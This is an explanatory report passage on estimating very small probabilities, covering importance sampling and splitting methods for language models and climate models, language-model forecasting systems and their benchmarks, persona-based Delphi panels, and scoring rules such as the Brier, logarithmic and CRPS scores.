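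Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it makes the event more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a machine fails only when six independent faults coincide, each with a 1 in 10 chance per run, so the true probability of failure is 1 in a million. We alter the simulator to give each fault a 1 in 2 chance. All six now coincide in about 1 run out of 64, so 6,400 runs produce about 100 failures. We weight each failure by its original probability divided by its altered one, which is 0.1^6/0.5^6, or 0.000064. Adding up the weights and dividing by the number of runs gives 100 × 0.000064/6,400, which is 1 in a million. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs to achieve the same accuracy.

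The estimate can be far too low if the alteration leaves out a route to failure. Suppose a cracked pipe can also cause the failure on its own, with a probability of 9 in a million, and nobody thought to make cracked pipes more common in the simulator. The true probability is now about 10 in a million. But there is a 94% chance that the 6,400 runs include no cracked pipe, in which case the estimate is still about 1 in a million. It would also look precise, because it is based on 100 failures.

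This problem, known as under-coverage, is serious for language models because a model can reach the same outcome through an enormous number of different texts. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, deal with it by training an altered copy of the model. The training pushes the copy towards a stand-in for the event and penalises it for concentrating on a few easy routes. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the stand-in could be the delete command alone. A stand-in that is too broad wastes some runs, but with one that is too narrow, the copy may never take some of the routes to the event. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights of the observed texts cannot prove that no routes are missing.

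They tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the smaller model, 128 samples per estimate gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, about a factor of 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in a billion from 1 in a million, but not 1 in 100 million from 1 in 20 million.

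Dorman and colleagues use the original model rather than a trained copy. They cut a finished text at some point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours the rare property. They then combine batches made with different strengths of bias to recover the original probabilities. Their rare event was hard-to-read text from a small model trained on children's stories. With the same number of tokens, about 400 million, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. Some of its tail estimates still changed by nearly their own size when the number of steps doubled, so they are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

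The method also produced examples, which revealed a pattern that a fitted tail would not have shown. Many of the least readable texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times, which no person would write but to which the model assigned fairly high probability. But when Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none of them. They attribute this to the method's reliance on small edits, which rarely lead to an isolated group of texts.

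### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the simulator as it is and approaches the event in stages. Suppose we start with 1,000 runs and keep the 100 that came closest to failure. We make ten copies of each and vary the copies at random, rejecting any variation that falls below the level already reached. That gives 1,000 runs again, all closer to failure than most of the originals. We keep the closest 100 of these and repeat. If the 100 runs kept at the sixth stage have all failed, the estimated probability of failure is (1/10)^6, or 1 in a million.

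Each stage measures a probability of 1 in 10, which is easy. If the copies became fully independent of one another, 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, would measure the overall probability to within about 10%. In practice the copies stay somewhat alike, so reaching that precision takes more runs.

Splitting requires varying a run slightly, and it is hard to vary a sentence slightly without changing it altogether. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore applies splitting to a model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its next token. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction, which had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The models were tiny, with one to four layers, so that about 4.3 billion plain samples could provide reference probabilities. Even then, the reference probabilities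 for the rarest events were based on about four occurrences each.

Methods that searched through actual text often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. A faster method, which recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent, systematically overestimated, and by more for rarer events. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and the faster method did better when underestimates counted for much more.

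### Weighted ensembles

A weighted ensemble also copies promising runs and thins out the others, but it tracks how much probability each run represents. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to answers that a model is still writing.

Suppose we start 100 answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 0.01. The model writes a few tokens of each, and we sort them by some measure of progress towards the behaviour of interest into a promising group of 10 and an unpromising group of 90. We draw 50 answers at random from each group, with repeats, and divide the group's total weight equally among them. Each promising answer now has a weight of 0.1/50, or 0.002, and each unpromising one has a weight of 0.9/50, or 0.018. We repeat these steps every few tokens until the answers are complete, then estimate the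 probability of the behaviour as the total weight of the answers that show it.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however we measure progress. Unbiased means right on average over many repeats, so a single estimate can still be far off. They tested the method on toxic endings to a children's story, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. With the best measure of progress, which used the model's internal state early on and a toxicity score later, the method was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. With the toxicity score alone, it was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, probably because a story's ending is hard to predict from its first words. Random groups were worse still, and 91% of the repeats returned zero.

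Even with the best measure, the standard deviation across repeats was larger than the probability itself. The reference value came from about a million plain samples, which amounts to only 13 toxic endings. Tests on a model with 8 billion parameters went well, but the events tested had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for plain sampling to be practical.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes after the samples are collected. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, which made the event between six and seven times as common, and reused their existing samples. Estimates from the weighted ensembles guided by the model's internal state were off by about 2% or less. Estimates from two methods that had steered the model towards the original event were about 60% too low, because those methods had rarely sampled the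 answers that the new definition added.

### Using an AI weather model as a guide

The usual measure of progress toward a heat wave is the current temperature, which poorly predicts the temperature several weeks later. When Lancelin and colleagues used this measure to simulate week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest, the estimates levelled off at events expected about once in 100 years, wrongly suggesting that heat waves could not get any worse.

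They solved this by using an AI model to identify promising simulations. They trained an emulator, a fast AI imitation of the slower physical climate model, on 100 years of that model's output. Then they started 400 climate model simulations in early July, with the goal of producing extreme heat in early August. At set times, the emulator forecast where each simulation was heading, and an algorithm duplicated the promising ones and ended others. The physical model still produced all the weather, and the algorithm corrected the probabilities to account for the duplication.

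With 400 simulations, this method matched the reference of 50,000 summers, even for events expected once in tens of thousands of years. Plain sampling with 400 simulations was accurate only for events expected at least once in about 50 years. For events expected once in 10,000 years, the method was generally more than 100 times as efficient as plain sampling. For France, however, the gain in the precision of the probabilities peaked at 25-fold and fell to 10-fold for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues attribute that fall mostly to sampling error.

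They also ran the emulator alone for 50,000 summers. Its frequencies were wrong even for events expected about once a decade, and they matched the reference in France at a return period of around 2,000 years only because the two curves happened to cross there. An AI model whose own probabilities are unusable can still be useful for guiding simulations, because that only requires ranking them correctly.

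### Storms made to order

Optimisation can find an extreme event much faster than any of these methods, but it gives no probability. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022. Using a weather model that is part physics and part AI, they adjusted the starting conditions slightly, 1,000 times, to bring the storm closer to a chosen result. In the simulation, Fiona turned west towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa. Sandy's was 940 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. The model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and a finer version gave 929 hPa.

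An emergency planner can use a storm like this to test a flood barrier, but an insurer can't price it, because the search for the worst case didn't track how unlikely each adjustment was. Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 forecasts from starting conditions with random alterations of similar size, and none came close to the manufactured storm. By the rule of three, its chance under such random alterations was below about 0.3%, though it could be far smaller. They suggest estimating the storm's likelihood from the chance of a hurricane meeting the kind of low-pressure trough that turned this one west. In their storm, that trough was close to the coldest on record for the time of year.

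Jones and colleagues raise the same problem for language models. A search for a prompt that makes a model misbehave can find one so unusual that no user would send it. The search can also find nothing because it covered the wrong prompts.

### The probability in the simulator

Every method in this section that samples a simulator estimates the event's probability in that simulator. More runs reduce the sampling error but not the difference between the simulator and the world. Lancelin and colleagues checked their results against a longer run of the same climate model, with an unchanging climate, and say they did not address how well the model's rare events match real ones. The 50,000 summers show that the method can estimate how often France has such a heat wave in the model, but that frequency could be wrong for the real climate.

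Sampling a language model directly has an advantage here, because the simulator is the system itself. The estimate applies to the real model, but only with the prompts and settings in the test. Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so their probabilities don't account for how often users send it. Splitting on activations loses some of the advantage because it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and some of the states it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

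For run 201, an engineer could simulate the six faults until the estimate's margin of error was 1%. But if the simulator leaves out the pipes, it will estimate 1 in a million when the true probability is 10 in a million, and more simulations won't reveal the mistake. Correcting for the flawed model would then matter far more than the simulation's margin of error.

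## Asking a language model for the probability

An engineer whose simulator leaves out the pipes could instead ask a language-model forecaster whether run 201 will end in a serious failure. The system might well find a report of a cracked pipe in a similar machine. But it would give a probability even if it found no such evidence, so the engineer needs to know how it produces the number and how accurate such numbers have been elsewhere.

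### From question to number

A forecasting system often starts by breaking the question into smaller ones. For run 201, these might be how often machines of this type fail early, what has changed since run 200, and whether a similar machine has failed recently. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the company Cassi AI. It generates sub-questions and search queries, keeps relevant, recent results, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

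*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the later stages in more detail. The system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, puts the same question to a language model ten times. In each run, the model chooses its own searches, basing each on earlier results, and then states a probability. The ten answers can differ a lot, because a run may miss an important article or settle on the wrong base rate, and because a language model's output is partly random. A supervisor, also a language model, reads the reasoning from all ten runs, identifies disagreements and searches for evidence to settle them. Its estimate replaces the average of the ten only if it reports high confidence in the change.

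Alur and colleagues tested versions of the system on 498 past questions. They compared the results with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Without search | 0.1230 |
| One run, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| With the supervisor and a final correction | 0.1076 |
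| Superforecasters | 0.1110 |

Averaging reduces the random variation between runs but not the mistakes that all ten share. Even different models tend to be wrong about the same questions. When Li and colleagues compared six models on questions that resolved after mid-2025, the correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome gives every model a large error, but ten similar answers are still much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

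Search helps most when the answer depends on recent news. On 64 prediction-market questions still open at the time of forecasting, Alur and colleagues' system got a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

News can also mislead a model. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 150 questions, with and without up to ten news snippets per question. Without news, one model correctly answered no when asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Given headlines suggesting such a rise was likely, it answered yes. Another question was when applications to an academic programme called MATS would open, and after receiving search results, the model confused the programme with the Mid-America Trucking Show. The effect of news varied widely. GPT-4.1's accuracy on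 finance questions rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%, though each category had only 25 questions. For estimates of rare harms, the tariff mistake is the most worrying kind, because the press covers many more possible disasters than actual ones.

### The final correction

Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving 60% where 85% would be right, so the last stage of their system moves every forecast away from 50%. It multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, a value they took from earlier theoretical work:

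log(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

This turns 40% into 33%, 5% into 0.6%, and 1% into 0.035%. The estimate of 1 in 325 for run 201, based on the class of early runs, would become about 1 in 22,000.

The correction improved the average score, but the largest gains came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Changes to forecasts near zero barely affect the Brier score, so the improvement is no evidence that 1% should have been 0.035%. Alur and colleagues also count it as hedging when a model stops at 95% on a settled question because "unexpected things might happen". For a rare event, that reluctance is reasonable. It resembles the allowance that Ord and colleagues recommend making for the chance that an argument is flawed, and the correction removes most of it. Anyone using such a system to estimate a small probability should ask for the uncorrected number as well as the corrected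 one.

### Level with the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet and scores the answers as the outcomes become known. Half the questions are "dataset questions", generated from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

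In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of parity than showing that there is none. The institute notes that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

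The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to compare them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) raises further objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but several of its points are sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise them as news arrives. A team would probably have done better, though the benchmark recovers some of the benefit of a group by using the median of about eight superforecasters per question.

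Good Judgment also argues that the questions are unlike those decision-makers bring to it, which involve new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and sparse data. The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions because they often require judgement about novel events. But two of its examples have long statistical records to draw on: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

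AI systems have since done well against human forecasters in a live contest. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with others in second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Topics included oil prices, limits on data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The winning system's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and all the questions resolved within about four months.

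### Do the systems add anything to the market price?

On ForecastBench's market questions, a forecaster can do well by repeating the market price, which the benchmark supplies. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system performed as well as the market and, by its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

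In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the accuracy of 527 ForecastBench entries with that of the market price. After correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. The comparison used the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters had seen. The price in their prompt was ten days older and somewhat less accurate.

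A better test of copying is to compare a forecaster's score with the score for submitting the price in the prompt unchanged. Dominus puts that score at 70.9, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better. Three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both seem to have added something beyond the price.

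That evidence is still limited. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions. Without the correction for multiple tests, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better than even the later price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. But the Forecasting Research Institute chose Cassi's system because of its high score on the same leaderboard, so the choice wasn't independent of the data.

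Alur and colleagues provide separate evidence from a system that they prevented from looking up market prices. On 76 market questions, the system scored 0.085 and the market price scored 0.096 (lower is better). On a harder set of 322 questions, each asked on five dates, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a weighted average of the two forecasts scored 0.106, better than either alone. The best systems therefore seem to use some information that the price does not reflect.

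The engineer has no market price for run 201. ForecastBench's baseline models, which have no search, score about 68 on the index when the prompt includes the market price and 51.5 when it doesn't, which is barely better than always answering 50%. A leaderboard score that depends on market prices is therefore a poor guide to how a system will do on a question without one.

### Tests on past questions

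Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so developers often test a system on past questions and try to hide from it everything that happened after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answer can still leak.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a test includes the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" and every question in the test had to resolve by January 2024. The answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set had resolved early this way. The problem is especially bad for rare harms, because a question with a distant deadline gets into such a test only if the harm has already occurred. A system that exaggerated the probability of every such harm would score well on those questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which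 every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions written from news reports have a similar bias, because journalists rarely report that an unlikely event didn't happen. One such dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Nobody would have asked that in advance, and if every such question came from a real report, the rarest events would seem common.

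Search results can leak the answer too, even when the developer restricts them by date. Web pages can be edited without their dates changing, and search engines use newer data to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A model's stated training cutoff doesn't rule out leaks either, since some models' answers seem to reflect later events.

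Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. Changing the forecast to 50% on every question with several suspect results changed the Brier score by less than 1%, so leakage probably doesn't explain their main result. Leakage mattered much more with another base model, which had the best score of any they tried on one test. Leaked information appeared in 17% of that model's news searches and affected 57% of the questions.

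ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup avoid these leaks by asking about future events, but a live contest can still reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who guesses the winner of an election and bases every related forecast on that guess. In an even race, the guess is right half the time, and the forecaster then scores better than someone who answered 50%. The winner of a large contest may therefore be someone whose gamble succeeded. Giving every disaster a probability of almost zero is a similar gamble, which scores well in any year without a disaster.

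### Low probabilities in the benchmarks

These benchmarks include many questions about unlikely events. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. That half includes near-certain events as well as unlikely ones, and Dominus doesn't report how many questions had a price below 5% or below 1%.

None of these evaluations reports calibration separately for forecasts below 5%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) notes that ForecastBench mainly measures accuracy rather than calibration. The closest result is in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compares forecasts with outcomes for 1,367 events in the Prophet Arena benchmark. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model there, was almost always right when it gave an event a probability below 10% or above 90%. The weakest model did much worse in those ranges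 but was similarly calibrated between them.

A range of 0 to 10% is too wide to check estimates of rare harms. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 200 events, half with a true probability of 0.1% and half with 9.9%. On average ten will happen, so the forecaster will look perfectly calibrated despite overestimating half the risks by a factor of 50. A useful check would have to distinguish 0.1% from 1%, which would take far more questions than these benchmarks contain.

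ForecastBench included a question on whether, before 2025, people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack. If the answer is no, forecasts of 2% and 0.1% both get a nearly perfect Brier score, and we can't tell from the outcome which was closer to the true risk.

Most benchmark questions also have aids to forecasting that an unprecedented harm lacks: deadlines within weeks or months, news coverage and often a market price. Developers can rerun a system on hundreds of resolved questions to learn from its mistakes, but an unprecedented event has no past answers to learn from.

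### Panels of language-model personas

Some risk estimates can't be checked against an outcome, such as the chance that a given type of attacker would succeed against a given type of target. Analysts often use the Delphi method for these. Experts independently write down their estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of what the others wrote, and revise. A Delphi study can take months. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces everyone involved with language models.

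In the main experiments, a panel consists of five personas running on one model. The cybersecurity panel includes a malware specialist, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona receives the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy of the model summarises the arguments without naming anyone, and the personas then revise their estimates. The final answer is usually the mean or median of the revised estimates. All the runs reported in the paper cost about $530 in total.

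Lorenz and Fritz first tested panels on quantities with known answers. Three cybersecurity benchmarks publish the success rates of AI agents at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers hid one success rate, showed the panel the others with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing figure. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

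Calibration error was lower still, at 1.6 to 4.1 points. It is based on the difference between the average estimate and the average true rate in each of ten ranges of estimates. It is smaller than the average error of a single estimate because overestimates and underestimates within a range cancel out.

The largest deviation in calibration came on one benchmark when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. The panel then had to extrapolate beyond the known success rates rather than interpolate between them, and estimating a harm worse than any on record also requires extrapolation. The panels' stated ranges were also too narrow, and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

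These tests used a single round of estimates, so they didn't check whether the discussion helps. In one later exercise, the discussion made an estimate worse. The question was about the average ransom among victims who pay. The briefing gave $550,000 as the average payment and 30% as the share of victims who pay. Four of the five Claude personas multiplied the two and first estimated about $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and estimated $575,000, but lowered its estimate to $275,000 after reading in the summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

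Five personas are also much less diverse than five experts. In another part of the same exercise, personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 points after it. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after. Discussion made each panel look more certain but barely narrowed the gap between the models.

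### From test questions to harms nobody can check

Lorenz and Fritz call accuracy on checkable quantities a necessary condition, but acknowledge that neither this accuracy nor agreement with experts can prove that an estimate of an uncheckable quantity is right. A panel that fails on known success rates shouldn't be used to estimate anything more difficult, and even a panel that passes may get the harder estimates wrong, for reasons the tests suggest.

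Most of the hidden success rates were large enough that an error of five percentage points mattered little. The two defensible estimates for run 201, 1 in 325 and 1 in 2,700, differ by less than 0.3 percentage points. A panel with the same average error as in the tests could still be wrong about run 201 by a factor of 100.

The panels also had close comparisons to work from. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true rates fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two benchmarks. The accuracy depended on knowing how the hidden agent compared with familiar ones, and an unprecedented harm may have no close comparison.

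Agreement with human experts is a limited check on a model's estimates. Murray and colleagues asked two human panels how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by 5 points on average, but the two panels differed by nearly 17. Models also learn from the same literature as the experts, so they may share the experts' mistakes.

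Estimates diverged more on questions further from known cases. A ransomware exercise started from an assumption of ten attackers without AI help. With the most capable AI in the exercise, the median estimate was 30 attackers from the human panel, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Claude. In another exercise, on how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels under high warming, both models' medians for 2050 were about half the human experts', and for 2300 the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody knows which of these estimates is best, but such wide disagreement is a good reason not to rely on a single panel.

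Human experts' estimates of uncheckable harms are also unproven, and a language-model panel is at least easy to rerun with different wording, evidence or models. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

The method is designed to supply individual quantities for a larger risk model, and it suits some of those quantities better than others. In the fault tree for run 201, a panel could estimate how often the shutdown fails when the alarm has already failed. If the true figure is 50%, an error of five points changes the overall risk by a tenth. The same error on the alarm's failure rate of 1 in 50 could more than triple the estimate or reduce it to zero, so that figure should come from bench tests.

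## Scoring estimates of events that almost never happen

Suppose an engineer puts the risk of a serious failure in run 201 at 1 in 325, and a colleague puts it at 1 in 2,700. If the run finishes without a serious failure, that outcome fits both estimates. A failure wouldn't refute either estimate, since neither is zero. Telling them apart takes many more outcomes and a score that separates small probabilities from very small ones.

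### How little one outcome shows

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%. One forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both nearly perfect. The expected score, for a true probability p and a forecast f, is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same for every forecaster, here 0.000999. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for error, which is zero for the correct forecast and (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, for the other. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) uses the same expectation to prove that the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gets the best expected score. For an event this rare, however, a forecast that is ten times too high worsens the expected score by only 0.000081.

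A single event can also erase that advantage. When it happens, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores 0.998 and the one who said 1% scores 0.980. That gap of 0.018 cancels the better forecaster's gains from about 180 occasions without the event. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that in small samples even perfect predictions can, by chance, score worse than a constant forecast of the observed base rate.

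### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6, a forecast of 0.1% scores 6.9, and a forecast of zero scores infinity.

The gap between two forecasters' logarithmic scores measures the strength of the evidence between them. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable one forecast made the outcome than the other did, and over independent forecasts the gaps add up. In the example, each occasion without the event adds ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905, to the case for 0.1%. Each event subtracts ln 10, or 2.303. The expected gain per forecast is

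0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.00. Each independent forecast adds 0.00674 on average, so it takes about 445 forecasts before the expected evidence favours the right forecaster by 20 to 1. The actual evidence depends on how many events happen to occur.

| Events in 450 forecasts | Chance, if the true probability is 0.1% | Resulting evidence |
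|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 59 to 1 for 0.1% |
| One | 29% | 6 to 1 for 0.1% |
| Two or more | 8% | At least 1.7 to 1 for 1%, the wrong forecast |

By the same calculation, separating the two estimates for run 201 would take about 1,560 further runs if 1 in 2,700 is correct, and about 790 if 1 in 325 is. So many are needed because the event is rare. If the true probability were 5% and the rival forecast 50%, also a tenfold error, six or seven forecasts would be enough.

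### When the events are connected

The figure of 450 assumes that no event makes another more likely. Suppose the 450 forecasts cover 45 sites with ten machines each, and the machines at a site share a power supply, so either all ten fail or none do. There are then only 45 independent outcomes, and the expected evidence is about 1.4 to 1. Someone who treated the machines as independent would report 20 to 1.

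Partial dependence between outcomes also makes a sample much less informative. When outcomes fall into groups of m with a correlation of r within each group, the effective sample size for an average is roughly the number of outcomes divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 450 forecasts provide about as much information as 82 independent ones, and it would take nearly 2,500 to match 450 independent forecasts.

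Cases used to score weather forecasts may not be independent in space or time. Van Velthoven and colleagues found only 28 cases in their 2022 sample where heat exceeded the old record by more than two local standard deviations. Each case was one grid cell at one time, and neighbouring cases may have belonged to the same heatwave. Forecasts also overlap in time, since a ten-day forecast issued today shares nine days with tomorrow's. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard way to compare two forecasters. The test can account for this dependence by including the correlations between nearby score differences in the margin of error.

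### Too high or too low

Scoring rules also differ in which errors they penalize more. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true probability of 10%. The 0% forecast gets the better expected Brier score because it is closer in absolute terms, even though it would lead someone to take no precautions against an event that happens one time in ten. The logarithmic score ranks the 25% forecast higher.

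The logarithmic score is still not a general safeguard against underestimates. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% raises the expected penalty by 0.0067, while a forecast of 0.01% raises it by only 0.0014. The increase is nearly five times as large for the tenfold overestimate as for the tenfold underestimate, and under the Brier score it is a hundred times as large. Both scores therefore penalise forecasters only lightly for understating a rare harm, as long as they don't forecast zero.

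*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a family of scores in which the evaluator sets this balance. At one setting, the Itakura-Saito loss, the tenfold underestimate is penalized nearly five times as heavily as the overestimate. The true probability still gets the lowest expected loss, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate. The proposed version adds a small constant that keeps the penalty for a zero estimate finite, which matters when many sampling methods return zero. The evaluator should choose the balance before seeing results, since the choice can change which method scores best.

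### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

A probabilistic forecast of temperature or case numbers gives the probability of exceeding any threshold, so each outcome can test more than a single yes-or-no prediction.

Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores an estimate of a single quantile. Suppose an engineer says there is a 90% chance that the temperature in a run will stay below 80 °C. If the temperature goes higher, the loss is 0.9 times the excess. If it stays lower, the loss is 0.1 times the shortfall. A temperature of 90 °C therefore gives a loss of 9, and one of 70 °C gives a loss of 1. The engineer gets the lowest average loss by naming the temperature that one run in ten exceeds. For the 99.9th percentile, the weights become 0.999 and 0.001, and a comparison of estimates depends heavily on the one run in 1,000 that exceeds that level.

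The CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score, covers the whole distribution. It is the Brier score integrated over every threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the actual outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 °C and 44 °C a 50% chance each, and the temperature turns out to be 40 °C. Between 40 and 44, F(z) is 0.5 and 1{y ≤ z} is 1, so the score is (0.5 − 1)² × 4, or 1 °C. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so someone who said 42 °C would score 2 °C. The CRPS rewards a forecast that is close to the outcome and has a spread that matches the forecaster's actual uncertainty.

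Most of that integral usually comes from ordinary values. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part beyond a chosen threshold. Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate it with a record of 40 °C and a bell-shaped forecast centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, this forecast scores about 1.45, while a forecast that was certain the record would stand scores 3. If the record stands, the first forecast scores about 0.60 and the second scores 0. The score therefore penalises both missed records and false alarms. It ignores differences below the threshold, so an evaluator needs the ordinary CRPS as well.

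In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that the ranking of language models can reverse between a score at one threshold and a score that includes the tail. Even their CRPS uses only five quantiles, the highest at the 90th percentile, so it barely tests how a model would estimate a 1% chance of harm.

Focusing on the tail doesn't remove the need for data either. Lerch and colleagues simulated a comparison between a normal distribution, which was correct, and a rival with heavier tails. They set the sample size so that about five observations would fall in the tail. With the most extreme thresholds, a test based on the ordinary logarithmic score identified the correct forecast much more often than tests based on weighted scores. The theoretical reason is that when one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares how probable the data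 are under each, as the logarithmic score does. In practice both forecasts are usually wrong, so this advantage isn't guaranteed. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also cautions that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. Scoring forecasts only when an extreme event happened rewards whoever always predicts disaster, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

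Suppose Vera and Otto forecast floods for 1,000 days. The true chance of a flood is 20% on the 50 stormy days and zero on the other 950. Vera states exactly those probabilities, while Otto says 90% every day. Floods occur on ten of the stormy days.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the ten flood days | Brier score on all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0.64 | 0.008 |
| Otto | 0.01 | 0.802 |

Lower is better, so an inquiry that looked only at the floods would conclude that Otto was the expert.

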